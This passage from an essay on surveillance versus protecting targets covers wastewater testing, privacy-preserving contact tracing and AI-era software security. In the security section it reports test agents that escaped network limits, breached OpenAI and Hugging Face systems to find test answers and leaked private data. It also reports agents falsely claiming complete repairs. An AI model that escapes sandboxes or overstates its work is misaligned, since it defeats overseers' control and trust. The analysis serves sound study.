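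*Multimodal genomic surveillance for respiratory pathogens at four U.S. international airports* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that 98.3 percent of air samples contained the Covid virus. A test that is positive nearly every time can't show that infections are rising, so the useful information about Covid came from sequencing, which identified the variants in circulation. Influenza A turned up in 17.2 percent of samples, and its rise and fall closely followed national figures from clinics, with a correlation of 0.86.

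A single reliable detection of a completely new pathogen would be alarming, but such a pathogen is hard to recognize. O'Connor's team detected 30 viral species with a method that enriches the sample for viruses chosen in advance. To find an unknown virus, a laboratory may have to sequence all the genetic material in the sample, of which the virus may be a tiny fraction.

Rare infections are also easy to miss. If one traveler in 1,000 has the virus, a plane with 200 passengers has an 18 percent chance of carrying at least one infected person, and ten such planes have an 86 percent chance. If only one traveler in 100,000 has it, reaching 86 percent takes 1,000 planes. These figures assume that every infected passenger leaves a detectable trace in the plane's wastewater, but some never use the toilet.

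### From a city to a household

The simplest way to make sewage testing more sensitive is to sample fewer people, so that less water dilutes each person's virus. Sampling fewer people also makes the testing more intrusive. If one member of a group is infected, a positive sample means that each member has a one in 500,000 chance of being that person in a large city, one in 200 on a plane, and one in four in a household.

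In August 2020 the University of Arizona found the coronavirus in the sewage from one dormitory. It tested the 311 people who lived and worked there and found two infected students without symptoms. This was a sensible use of tests and far less intrusive than testing the whole campus every day, but it still led to two students being identified and isolated.

Testing a group's sewage becomes a way of tracking people when somebody has a list of the group's members and the power to test or detain them, not at any particular group size. An airline knows who was on each flight, so 200 passengers are more exposed than 200 shoppers who used the same public toilet. Sewage also contains traces of drugs and human DNA, and researchers already estimate cities' drug use from it. A police force could apply the same method to a single building. A law could guard against this by setting a minimum population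 for each sample, limiting the tests to listed pathogens and requiring laboratories to destroy leftover samples. A search for unknown pathogens would need an exception to the list, with a rule against reading the human DNA.

### The American programs in 2026

The US National Wastewater Surveillance System, which began in September 2020, supports monitoring in all 50 states and seven territories, according to the American Society for Microbiology (ASM). It has depended on emergency money. In February, Water Online's *National Wastewater Surveillance System Funding Appears Secure For 2026* (2026) suggested that a new spending law had ended that dependence. But in May, the Washington Examiner's *CDC wastewater surveillance funding drying up* (2026) reported that, according to a senior official, the program was running on unspent Covid funds. Health organizations asked Congress for at least $120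 million for the next fiscal year, or about 35 cents per American.

Staffing is a constraint as well as money. By May the CDC had lost about 28 percent of its workforce since the end of fiscal 2024, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Chronic Underinvestment and Recent Disruptions Have Weakened U.S. Public Health System*. The agency still updated *Traveler-Based Genomic Surveillance Data*, its page on samples from international airports, in late October.

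Officials also have to decide what level of virus is alarming. Truthout's *CDC Maps Are Downplaying the Current Surge in COVID-19 Infections*, a critical commentary, reports that between 2024 and 2026 the CDC raised its threshold for "high" Covid activity by more than 75 percent. For the week ending November 21, 2026, at least 37 states would have been in a higher category under the old thresholds. The CDC has given technical explanations for the change, and there may be good reasons for it, but a local health department that acts when its state reaches "high" will now act later.

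### Phone alerts without a central record

Sewage can tell a city that a virus is present, but somebody still has to warn the people who have been exposed. Human contact tracers ask a patient whom they met, which is slow and misses the stranger on the bus. Troncoso, Payer and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing*, designed a system called DP-3T that lets phones give the warning. Its simplest version works in four steps:

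1. Each day the phone computes a new secret number, called a seed, from the previous day's seed. From this it generates identifiers that look random. If each lasts 15 minutes, there are 96 a day.
2. The phone broadcasts its current identifier by Bluetooth. Nearby phones store it with the date and the signal strength, a rough guide to distance.
3. If the user tests positive and the health authority authorizes it, the user can send a server the seed from the first day they were contagious. The calculation runs only forward, so this seed gives away the identifiers for later days but not earlier ones. The phone then starts again with a fresh random seed.
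4. Every phone regularly downloads the new seeds, recalculates the identifiers and looks for them in its own log. If it finds enough close contact, it alerts its owner.

The server holds a list of random numbers and dates that takes up 34 bytes per patient, so with 10,000 new cases a day, each phone would download only 340 kilobytes daily. The server never receives anyone's log of encounters, so a court that ordered the operator to hand over everything would still not learn who had met whom. Health officials don't learn who received an alert unless that person contacts them. Both the server and the phones delete data after 14 days.

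Apple and Google built a very similar system into their phones' operating systems, which generated a new seed each day. In some rival designs, the health authority created the identifiers. *SpreadMeNot* (2020) points out that in one such European proposal, PEPP-PT, anyone with the authority's keys could track every registered user.

The decentralized design exposes infected people to some extent. *Privacy-Preserving Contact Tracing* (2020) objects that DP-3T favors the privacy of contacts over that of patients. After a patient uploads a seed, somebody who had placed Bluetooth receivers around a neighborhood could work out which recorded signals came from that patient's phone, and so where the patient had been. Troncoso and colleagues offer a more private version that hides the identifiers and lets patients leave out particular hours, but it requires larger downloads. No version can prevent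 a contact who met only one person that day from identifying the patient after receiving an alert.

Even without a central record, police could also check whether two phones had been close together if they seized both. In the simplest version, each phone stores its own recent seeds and the identifiers it has received, so an investigator who could read both phones could look for a match. This requires already having two suspects, so it is much more limited than searching a whole population.

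### What the app in England and Wales achieved

England and Wales launched an app on the Apple and Google system in September 2020. *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 App* (Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues, 2021) covers its use through the end of 2020. About 16.5 million people, or 28 percent of the population, used it regularly. An alert requires both people to have the app, so if users and non-users had mixed at random, alerts would have been possible for only about 8 percent of encounters (0.28 × 0.28).

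Wymant and colleagues estimated its effect in two ways. Their model used the 1.7 million alerts. About 6 percent of the people alerted later tested positive, close to the 6.9 percent among close contacts whom human tracers reached. They assumed that quarantine prevented 61 percent of transmission from the people alerted, and estimated that this averted 284,000 cases, with a plausible range of 108,000 to 450,000. About 100,000 of the people alerted tested positive, so the estimate implies that quarantine prevented nearly three later cases for each of them on average. That is possible in a growing epidemic, but it depends heavily on how many people stayed at home. Wymant and colleagues cite surveys in which between 11 percent and over 80 percent of people said they followed the quarantine rules.

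Wymant and colleagues also compared neighboring local areas where different shares of the population used the app. Areas with more users were richer and more rural, and already had different numbers of cases before the launch, so the researchers compared only neighbors that started with similar case numbers. They estimated that the app averted 594,000 cases, with a range from 317,000 to 914,000. There were 1.9 million recorded cases in the period, so the app would have prevented 13 percent of the cases expected without it according to the model, and 24 percent according to the comparison.

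The comparison may overestimate the app's effect if people in areas with many users were also more careful in other ways. The model may underestimate it if users kept their distance because they knew the app was recording encounters. Wymant and colleagues think the truth probably lies in between. A change to the app in late October provides some further evidence. According to *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales*, by Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues (2023), the change multiplied alerts per case by 2.9, and the estimated effect grew by a factor of 2.4 to 2.8. They estimate the app prevented about a million cases and 9,600 deaths in its first year.

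The ranges are wide partly because the app protected privacy. Kendall (2021) notes in *Impact of NHS COVID 19 app* that the app's design left researchers with very little data. Officials also couldn't check whether people obeyed alerts. In practice, the app was not purely voluntary. When the government required visitors to some venues to leave their details, scanning a code with the app was the easy way to comply, and the number of active users rose to 18 million by early July 2021. It then fell steadily, possibly because of the large number of alerts that summer, which the press called a "pingdemic".

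### TraceTogether and the Singapore police

Singapore's TraceTogether, which ran on phones and small tokens, followed the centralized approach. The health ministry issued the identifiers and could match them to registered users, so officials could learn from a patient's uploaded log whom the patient had been near. MustShareNews' *SNDGO Acknowledges Error In Not Stating That Police Can Access Data* reports that more than 70 percent of people were using it by December 21, 2020, and that they had been expecting it to become compulsory in public places. At 70 percent use, it could cover about half of encounters, six times the British share.

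Singapore's government had promised to use its Covid tracing data only against the virus (Bloomberg, *Singapore Passes Law to Use Covid Tracing for Criminal Probes*, 2021). On January 4, 2021, the minister of state Desmond Tan told Parliament that the police could obtain any data, including TraceTogether data, for criminal investigations (*Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data Will Be Used*, 2021). The police had already used TraceTogether data in a murder case. Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister who had given the earlier assurance, said he "had not thought of the CPC", the Criminal Procedure Code that gives police this power (Asia Law Network, *Why is everyone suddenly buzzing about TraceTogether?*).

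Within a month, Parliament used an urgent procedure to pass a law limiting police use of the data to seven categories of serious offense, including murder, rape, kidnapping and drug trafficking that carries the death penalty. The government argued in *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions* that denying the police such evidence entirely would be against the public interest. The law broke the original promise but also narrowed police powers, since the code had let the police obtain the data for any offense. One gap is that if a court tries a serious and a minor offense together, the data may be used for both, because separating it "would not be feasible" (Tan, in *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill Wrap-Up Speech*).

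Balakrishnan's explanation is believable. A general law already let police use any record they could reach as evidence, so health records could become evidence without a secret plan. A promise about how officials will use data is therefore weak unless somebody checks it against every existing power to demand that data.

### Revealing only what a decision needs

Technical limits can protect privacy better than a promise can. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "structured transparency" for systems that enforce rules about who may know what, when, and for what purpose. A sniffer dog is an old example, because it can indicate that a bag is safe without revealing what is inside.

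Trask and colleagues identify three obstacles. Anyone who receives information can copy it. Useful facts come bundled with others, as when a driver's license shows a bartender your address as well as your age. An overseer who checks for abuse also sees the data and could abuse it.

Cryptography helps most with the last two. Suppose two hospitals have 37 and 58 patients with an unusual pneumonia, and three agencies need the total but not each hospital's figure. The first hospital picks two random numbers below 1,000, say 412 and 850, then chooses a third, 775, so that the three add up to a number ending in 037. The second hospital splits 58 into 90, 333 and 635 in the same way. Each agency receives one number from each hospital, adds the pair and keeps the last three digits, which gives 502, 183 and 410. These add up to 1,095, and the last three digits give the total, 95 patients.

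Two agencies that combined their numbers without the third would learn nothing, because the missing number could be anything. All three have to take part, so any one of them can stop the process by refusing. The same principle could require a court, a health agency and a privacy regulator to cooperate before anyone opened a record.

The mathematics does not limit which questions the agencies can ask. If they also compute the second hospital's figure alone, they get 58 and can find the other hospital's figure by subtraction. Designers can limit such deductions by adding a little random error to each answer, but this makes the answers less precise. Cryptographic signatures can prove that a hospital sent a figure, but not that it counted correctly. Cryptography also cannot prevent someone who has learned an answer from repeating it, or three agencies from agreeing to do something wrong. Trask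 and colleagues ask "ideal for whom?" and accept that a perfectly enforced system can serve bad ends.

### When the rules change

Critics of such safeguards can reply that the rules will change as soon as there is a crisis. Singapore revised its rules over a murder inquiry, and a government that had just lost a city would be under far more pressure. If the three keyholders are all in one country, a single emergency law could compel them. Putting one abroad would make that harder, but few governments would accept a foreign institution's veto over their own security. Encrypting the footage in Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon would have the same weakness, since everyone would already be wearing the cameras when the rules changed.

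A system that never collects a central record is much harder to convert to surveillance. A government that stores such a record can change the rules and search years of people's past movements the next day. To misuse a decentralized alert system, it would have to change the software on millions of phones, and could then record only what happened afterward. Apple and Google would also have to cooperate or give way. In 2020 Britain abandoned its centralized app partly because Apple's restrictions on Bluetooth kept it from working reliably on iPhones, so unelected executives acted as a real check on the government.

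Collecting less data also limits what officials can do in an emergency. Troncoso and colleagues deliberately built DP-3T so that it cannot locate places where infected people gather or check that patients stay at home. This was a reasonable tradeoff for Covid. If a disease killed a third of the people it infected, a government would probably want names, which human contact tracers could still collect one patient at a time.

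## Software security when AI finds the flaws

Protecting targets could replace watching people more easily in software than in most fields, because a programmer who finds a flaw can often repair it within days and send the fix to every user without knowing who might have exploited it. A laboratory that finds a new virus in sewage, by contrast, still needs a vaccine or a mask to stop it. In 2026, AI companies began trying this approach on a large scale, using their strongest models to search popular programs for flaws. They also withhold those models from most people and monitor the customers who get them, so the defense has brought some surveillance of its own.

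### From discovery to installation

A security flaw is a mistake in a program that lets someone do what its owner never intended, such as read other people's files. To close it, someone has to find it, programmers have to write and test a repair (a patch), and everyone who runs the program has to install the patch. Releasing a patch can increase the danger to people who delay installing it, because attackers can learn from it that the flaw exists and roughly where it is.

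The WannaCry attack of 2017 shows how much software security depends on people installing patches. It locked the files on hundreds of thousands of computers for ransom. Murphy and Stone (2025) recount in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that it used a Windows flaw the US National Security Agency had kept secret for years. Microsoft had released a patch two months before the attack, so computers that had it installed were safe. The attack caused more than $4 billion in economic losses, although victims paid only about $250,000 in ransom.

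Murphy and Stone expect AI to shorten the time between the announcement of a flaw and the first attacks on it. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) cites a campaign that year against newly disclosed flaws in PaperCut, office printer management software. Using hundreds of AI agents, the attacker broke into a first real system in under four hours and eventually into at least 440 systems in 48 countries. Waiting two months to install a patch was already dangerous in 2017 and is much more so now.

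### Running out of flaws

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, defenders gain the advantage only after finding most of a program's flaws. Few organizations have been able to afford such a thorough search, but AI has made searching much cheaper.

The best-known example is the browser Firefox. Its developer, Mozilla, first searched for flaws with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, which led to 22 security fixes in one release. Mozilla then used an early version of a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, Firefox 150, released in April 2026, fixed 271 flaws found in that search. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs that month, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months combined.

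Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, called the defects "finite" and said that defenders could "finally find them all," according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. Mozilla also said that an elite human researcher could have found every bug it had seen. This supports Holley's view, because if the flaws are of kinds that experts already recognize, finding the rest is mostly a matter of effort. If the model had found kinds that no expert would recognize, a stronger model might find more.

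In November, OpenAI researchers in effect tested the claim. They used a new model, GPT-6 Cyber, to find another 81 unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla rated as high severity, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating*. Either Mozilla had not found every flaw by April or programmers had added new ones since, and probably both are true. If the earlier search missed most of the 81, repeated searches with better models should find fewer each time. If most of them are new, developers will have to keep searching, but they could do it before each release instead of afterward. Murphy and Stone describe Google doing this with SQLite, a widely used database program. AI found a bug that human reviewers had overlooked, and the developers fixed it before releasing the code.

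OpenAI also searched the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers and Android phones. It reported working exploits (proofs that an attacker could use a flaw) for 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown. PCQuest's *From Firefox to Linux* explains that these flaws let someone with limited access to a machine gain more control, but don't necessarily allow an attack over the internet. The search cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per exploitable flaw. A criminal group with the same model could also afford that, so it matters a great deal who searches first.

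It is less clear how many of these flaws have been fixed. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, relaying other outlets, says that the software's owners have patched everything OpenAI reported. But the Indian Express says that OpenAI sent the Linux maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches, and that Mozilla had only begun releasing fixes. The Indian Express account is more plausible, because maintainers have to check every patch before they accept it.

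The security writer Bruce Schneier agreed with Mozilla that the technology favors defenders if they can write patches and get them to users quickly (Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*). One of his readers commented that the post reminded them of a Firefox update they hadn't bothered to install.

### Removing whole classes of flaws

Developers can also prevent certain mistakes through their choice of programming language. In older languages such as C, programmers manage memory by hand, and a mistake can let an attacker read or overwrite data that should be out of reach. Microsoft and Google's Chrome team have each attributed about 70 percent of their serious flaws to such mistakes. Languages such as Rust, Java and Go prevent nearly all of them, either by rejecting faulty code before it runs or by stopping the program when the error occurs.

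Rewriting all the old code would take decades, but Google's experience with Android suggests it may not be necessary. Its programmers mostly left the old code alone and wrote new code in memory-safe languages. Memory errors fell from 76 percent of Android's security flaws in 2019 to 24 percent in 2024, because most flaws are in new code, and people gradually find and fix those in old code.

Memory-safe languages do not prevent mistakes in a program's logic. WannaCry exploited a memory error that a memory-safe language would probably have prevented. But the flaw that exposed the records of about 148 million Americans at the credit bureau Equifax the same year was in Apache Struts, a framework written in Java, which is memory-safe.

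Formal verification can prove mathematically that a program meets a written specification on every possible input, whereas a test covers only the inputs somebody tried. In 2009 Australian researchers completed such a proof for seL4, a small operating-system kernel. The proof took about 20 person-years for fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and the Linux kernel has tens of millions. AI could reduce that labor, but Murphy and Stone think that only some well-equipped companies will be able to verify their software this way. A proof also depends on its assumptions, such as how the processor behaves. In 2018 researchers showed that flaws in the design of most modern processors could leak secrets from programs that contained no mistakes.

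### AI agents attacking each other's repairs

Finding a flaw first helps defenders only if they can repair it. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, October 2026) tested AI agents on both finding and repairing flaws. Earlier tests had mostly used published flaws, whose solutions a model might have seen in training. This one used five pieces of software with no public solutions. Four contained flaws that the team had investigated, including some it had reported privately that were still unpatched. The fifth was a protocol that the team had altered itself. Fixed test programs, rather than an AI, graded the results.

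Seven AI systems tried to exploit and to repair the same flaws. On average, they scored higher at repairing them in two of the five environments and higher at exploiting them in the other three. In two of those three, no system earned any credit for a repair.

The team also tested three systems on 209 memory flaws that were already public:

| System | Flaws exploited | Flaws repaired |
|---|---|---|
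| GPT-5.3-Codex | 161 | 175 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 167 | 120 |
| GPT-5.5 | 201 | 178 |

GPT-5.5 exploited 40 more flaws than OpenAI's older GPT-5.3-Codex but repaired only three more. Defenders should worry if exploitation keeps improving faster than repair, though two models from one company don't establish a trend. Some kinds of flaw were especially hard to repair. For example, Opus 4.7 exploited all 20 flaws in which a program used memory it had already released, but repaired only 11. Memory-safe languages largely prevent that mistake, so programmers who use them have fewer such flaws to repair.

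The most lopsided result came from repeated contests in which agents took turns attacking and repairing the same software. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender went first and submitted new code.

The scoring explains part of this. A defender won only if the repaired program could be built, resisted attack and still worked, so the attacker won if the patch broke the program, even without a successful attack. The attacker could also read the patch and, where one existed, the original exploit. Of the attackers' 115 wins, 25 came from the two environments where no system had earned any credit for a repair, even when no attack followed.

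So the result does not mean that attackers got past 98 percent of working patches. Heldt and colleagues examined only five rounds in detail, and in one of them an attacker clearly defeated a patch that had stopped the original exploit. The rounds were also not independent, because the same agents continued from one to the next, and a defender stuck on a hard flaw could lose repeatedly over it. In 524 stretches of testing in which the defender had already stopped the original exploit, a different exploit still worked in 92, or 18 percent. This less alarming figure suggests that many of the 115 wins were against repairs that never worked, though the comparison is rough because some stretches tested half-finished repairs.

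Unlike the agents, real defenders can also take a system offline, limit who may connect to it, look for intruders and ask an experienced programmer to review the patch. The five environments were software that the researchers knew well rather than a random sample, so other software might give different results. In two further sets of tasks, on cryptography, agents scored higher on repair than on attack.

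The study gives clearer evidence against trusting an agent's report of its own work. Agents claimed a complete repair in 12 of the graded attempts on nonpublic software, but nine of those repairs were incomplete. A company that relied on such claims when installing patches would often believe it was safe when it wasn't. Agents told to review their work in a structured way did better than agents given general review instructions in only one of nine comparisons.

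### The slowest stage decides

Defenders also have to repair flaws fast enough. Cosandal and colleagues model this as a race between defender and attackers. New flaws keep appearing, the defender discovers each one after a random delay, and discovered flaws queue for repair. Meanwhile, each open flaw attracts attackers, who attract more, much as an infection spreads.

Let the number of attackers on an open flaw grow at rate *κ*. The average number of exploits per flaw stays finite only if

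*κ* < discovery rate and *κ* < repair rate − rate of new flaws

The right-hand side of the second condition is the defender's spare repair capacity, which is what remains after keeping up with new flaws. In their example, AI then doubles the rates at which the defender discovers and repairs flaws, and also doubles the rate at which flaws attract attackers:

| | Before AI | After AI doubles both sides |
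|---|---|---|
| Growth in attackers | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Discovery rate | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Spare repair capacity | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| Average exploits per flaw | 34 | No finite average |

The rate at which attackers arrive doubles from 0.40 to 0.80, while the rate at which they finish and leave stays at 0.25. Attacker growth is the difference between these rates, so it more than triples. The defender becomes six times faster at what was previously its slowest step, but only twice as fast at discovery, which is now too slow. To withstand attackers twice as strong, the defender in this example would have to become more than 2.2 times as fast.

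The average damage has no finite value because the few flaws that stay open longest do so much damage that the average keeps rising as one counts more flaws. This doesn't mean that attackers exploit every flaw without end. If the rates in the table are per week, fewer than 1 percent of flaws are still undiscovered after ten weeks, but the number of attackers on each of those has grown roughly 245-fold. In a second version of the model, attackers lose interest as a flaw ages, and the average stays finite.

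The first version is very sensitive near its limit. Raising the attacker arrival rate in the "before" column from 0.40 to 0.43, less than 8 percent, triples the average from 34 to about 102 exploits per flaw. Cosandal and colleagues also prove that a defender who can move effort between discovery and repair should first assign enough to keep up with new flaws, then divide the rest equally. This assumes that equal effort produces equal speed in both, which may not be true now that AI has made discovery so much easier.

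*A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, tested a simpler version of the model on records of more than 4,000 flaws in open-source programs, whose code anyone can read. A few flaws stayed open far longer than the rest. In this model, too, AI that speeds up attackers and defenders equally can raise the number of successful exploits more than proportionally. When Yun and colleagues replayed the records with software that moved repair effort to where it was needed, the average number of open flaws fell by more than 90 percent without a larger budget. The real gain would be smaller, because the volunteers who maintain open-source programs cannot move between projects as easily as a simulated workforce.

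Neither paper treats installation as a separate stage. In both models the danger ends when the defender completes the patch, but WannaCry hit many victims who had not installed a patch that was already available.

### Attackers who adapt

Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, studies how much a defense is worth when attackers can work on defeating it. In his model, AI helps an attacker by making attacks stronger, and also by wearing down whatever defense is in place. For a target that would fall half the time if nobody spent anything, the formula reduces to

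chance of a break-in = attack strength ÷ (attack strength + 1 + defense strength)

In an example with invented numbers, an attack of strength 1 succeeds 9 percent of the time against a defense of strength 9. If AI doubles the attacker's strength, the success rate rises to 17 percent. If it also halves the value of the defense, for example by finding ways to evade detection, the rate rises to 27 percent. The more a defender has spent, the more the attacker gains by weakening the defense, so part of each additional dollar spent on defense is lost. Bono thinks defenders can reduce this loss by using AI to attack their own systems but can't eliminate it, because they must fix each flaw they find without interrupting their business.

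Bono considers a defender's ability to connect warning signs from different places decisive. Suppose a company must spread the defense in the example over ten systems. If it defends each one separately, each has a defense strength of only 0.9 and a 34 percent chance of falling, and at least one will almost certainly fall. If a warning on one system improves detection on all of them equally, the chance for each returns to 9 percent. Bono says this completely neutralizes the attacker's advantage from having more targets, but he is referring to what each side gains from an extra unit of spending. The chance that at least one of the ten falls is still 61 percent.

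No company can see an attacker's whole campaign, because the evidence is spread across the attacker's victims. Bono argues that companies will share too few warnings, since each one bears the burden of sharing and gets only a small part of the benefit. He also argues that they will spend too much on private defenses whose main effect is to send attackers to somebody else, as a steering-wheel lock sends a thief to another car. He bases both conclusions on economic reasoning and does not solve a model with many defenders.

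Sharing warnings is also a kind of monitoring. Signs of a break-in appear in records of who logged in, from where, and what they opened, and most of those records are about ordinary employees. Pooling them across thousands of organizations would give whoever runs the pool a detailed view of many people's working lives, unless the pool uses something like the split-number method that let hospitals share a total without revealing their own figures.

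### Organizations that patch late

Even if a well-run software company stays ahead of attackers, many of its customers might not. Murphy and Stone call organizations with old software, few security staff and slow updates "trailing-edge". They cite a 2025 British government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 19 percent had trained staff in security during the past year.

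Large organizations can also fail to patch known flaws, as Equifax did in 2017. The makers of Apache Struts announced a flaw in the software on March 6. The US government warned Equifax, which circulated the alert and patched its systems within days but missed one old application because it had no complete list of the software it ran. Attackers got in through that application on May 13, and Equifax took 76 days to notice. An audit years earlier had recommended automatic patching and a proper software inventory, but the company had not followed the advice.

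Many such organizations escape attack because they aren't worth a skilled person's time. If breaking into a small firm takes $5,000 worth of work and brings in $2,000 on average, a criminal looks elsewhere. If AI cuts the cost to $200, every such firm becomes worth attacking. Murphy and Stone also expect AI to make attackers harder to identify, because investigators often rely on personal habits, such as reused code and working hours. In Becker's terms, both the cost of the crime and the chance of punishment fall, so light enforcement deters less crime.

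Other writers are less sure that attackers will gain overall. Lohn concludes that the field is too varied for a single answer. Caleb Withers's *Tipping the Scales* (2025), published by the American security think tank CNAS, says that AI has traditionally helped defenders but that the newest models may help attackers more. One reason it gives is the growing cost of running the most capable models. An attacker can spend that money on one target, whereas a defender has to cover everything. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* argues that AI will favor defense in the long term, because defense needs speed and accuracy, at which AI excels, while attack needs creativity and deception, at which AI is poor. The claim about attack has become harder to support since a model developed exploits for 948 Linux flaws. Even if AI favors defense overall, a company that doesn't install patches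 won't benefit.

The remedy for ordinary users is to make security automatic, as carmakers did when they built immobilizers into every new car. Browsers and phones now update themselves, and a small firm that keeps its files with a large provider is also protected by that provider's security staff. Machines that control factories, power stations and hospital equipment are harder to update, since a faulty update can stop production or endanger a patient, and the manufacturer may no longer exist. Companies also rarely pay for the harm that a breach does to other people, so many have too little incentive to spend more on security. Legal liability, which Buterin favors for AI, would strengthen that incentive.

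### What the models could do by late 2026

Criminals and government-linked groups were already using AI tools in real attacks by February 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which relies on analyses by AI companies. The Next Web reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, later confirmed that Claude Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage network attacks without human help.

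OpenAI rates its models' cyber abilities under its own safety framework, in which "Critical" is the highest level. It first gave that rating in September, to the general-purpose GPT-6 Astra, and gave it to GPT-6 Cyber on November 5. It had rated the previous specialized model, GPT-5.6 Cyber, "High". On ExploitGym, which tests the ability to exploit flaws, GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5 percent and its predecessor 32.1 percent, according to PCQuest.

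The clearest evidence from outside a test came by accident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing agents with reduced safeguards on cyber tasks in a supposedly sealed environment. According to Heldt and colleagues' summary of OpenAI's account, the agents coordinated through unauthorized channels and used previously unknown flaws to get around the limits on their network access. They broke into OpenAI's own research systems and the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, to look for solutions to the test. They also copied private test data into a public data set. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part.

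The Irregular Warfare Initiative takes the breach as a sign that AI attackers are unpredictable, and says their generic or heavy-handed tactics can be easy to detect. That may help against clumsy attackers, but these agents had already broken into two companies. Checking identities to keep dangerous models away from bad customers would not have stopped the breach, because no customer was involved. OpenAI has since used a simulation of the incident to train GPT-6 Cyber. In controlled tests, the model left off-limits systems alone in 99.93 percent of trials without safety instructions and in all trials with them. If real use resembled the tests, a million such tasks without the instructions would produce about 700 failures.

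### Vetted defenders first

Anthropic and OpenAI have both given their strongest cyber models to defenders first. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to a small group of organizations under a program called Project Glasswing. OpenAI added two levels of access to its own program, Daybreak, in August, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work, and Daybreak Red is for authorized testers who break into systems to find their weaknesses. OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Cyber to a few Red customers because it could "supercharge cyberattacks" in the wrong hands, according to *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026). It plans to extend access to all approved Red customers within weeks.

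This uses the head start that Pilz and colleagues describe, and it worked for Firefox. Mozilla used Mythos to find 271 flaws and shipped the fixes while the model was still unavailable to the public. But the head start depends on restricting access to such models. OpenAI checks customers' identities and account security, and monitors for rule-breaking. For high-risk requests, the model also contacts OpenAI more often during the work. Security professionals already had to earn a bank's trust before testing its defenses, but now a private company also decides who may use the best tools and can watch how they use them.

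The monitoring covers thousands of professionals, not the public, and customers can refuse to let OpenAI train models on their work. The monitoring also protects the head start, since a successful copy of OpenAI's models would have no checks. OpenAI says some groups are trying to make such copies by "distilling" its models, which means training a cheaper model on their answers.

Restricting access also keeps the tools from many people who need them. A water utility with two technicians is unlikely to join a program for professional testers. OpenAI has tried to compensate by creating a $1 billion program for security staff who protect infrastructure such as water systems and the electrical grid, and by partnering with Dragos, a firm that specializes in industrial control systems. It also says it is devoting a significant amount of computing power to finding and patching flaws in open-source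 software for free. This may reach more organizations than any access program, because a fix to widely used software protects everyone who installs it, including those OpenAI would never vet.

### How long a restriction can help

A restricted model gives defenders a head start only until attackers can get something equally good. Their most likely source is an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer has published. The research group Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by about three months on average.

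In cybersecurity the gap may be smaller. Two open-weight models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, scored 0.59 and 0.52 at attacking Heldt and colleagues' nonpublic software, compared with 0.60 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 0.13, as did the system the researchers reached through Daybreak Blue. Each system had only nine or ten comparisons, and the systems ran with different tools. OpenAI's low scores may also reflect its safeguards rather than its models' ability. The Vanguard USA reports that some security researchers think the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

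Defenders can use open-weight models too, and GLM-5.3 had the highest repair score of the seven systems. Once an open-weight model matches a restricted one, the restriction mostly hinders honest users, and the developer should lift it. Any particular model therefore needs to be restricted only temporarily, perhaps for months.

Three months is plenty of time for Firefox, which can ship fixes within weeks and updates itself on most computers. It is too short for a company like Equifax, which had ignored an audit's advice for years. Devices whose makers no longer send out updates will stay exposed to the Linux flaws however long OpenAI restricts its model.

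But developers will keep producing stronger models, and each will start a new head start with its own vetted customers and monitoring. The restrictions could therefore continue indefinitely, even though no single one lasts long. They would become unnecessary if stronger models stopped finding serious flaws in up-to-date software. A developer could check this before each release by having trusted testers run the new model on fully updated versions of the most widely used programs. If it found almost nothing that existing open-weight models had missed, there would be little reason to hold it back for the sake of those programs. The 81 Firefox flaws found in November show that software had not reached this point, even in the case of a browser whose developers had spent most of the year looking for flaws.

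## Harms that have no target to protect

A software patch works because the owner of the computer wants to keep the attacker out. Cockpit doors and masks work for the same reason: somebody on the victim's side controls a boundary and can strengthen it. Some harms have no such boundary, and they fall into four groups:

| Harm | Example | Why a shield fails |
|---|---|---|
| The offender controls the victim | Abuse in a home, cruelty to animals, mistreatment of digital minds | The offender is already inside |
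| Making or keeping something is the crime | Images of child sexual abuse | Everyone who handles the images may want them |
| Many small acts add up | Bostrom's "worse global warming" | No single act is worth blocking |
| An accident destroys everything | Bostrom's "surprising strangelets" | Nobody knows there is anything to guard against |

In the interception formula, defense lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds or the damage it does. Where defense can do neither, a society can reduce the number of attempts, detect more of them, or accept the harm from the rest. Watching everyone is the most thorough way to detect attempts, but not the only one. How well detection needs to work depends on how much harm a single undetected violation does.

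### Abuse at home

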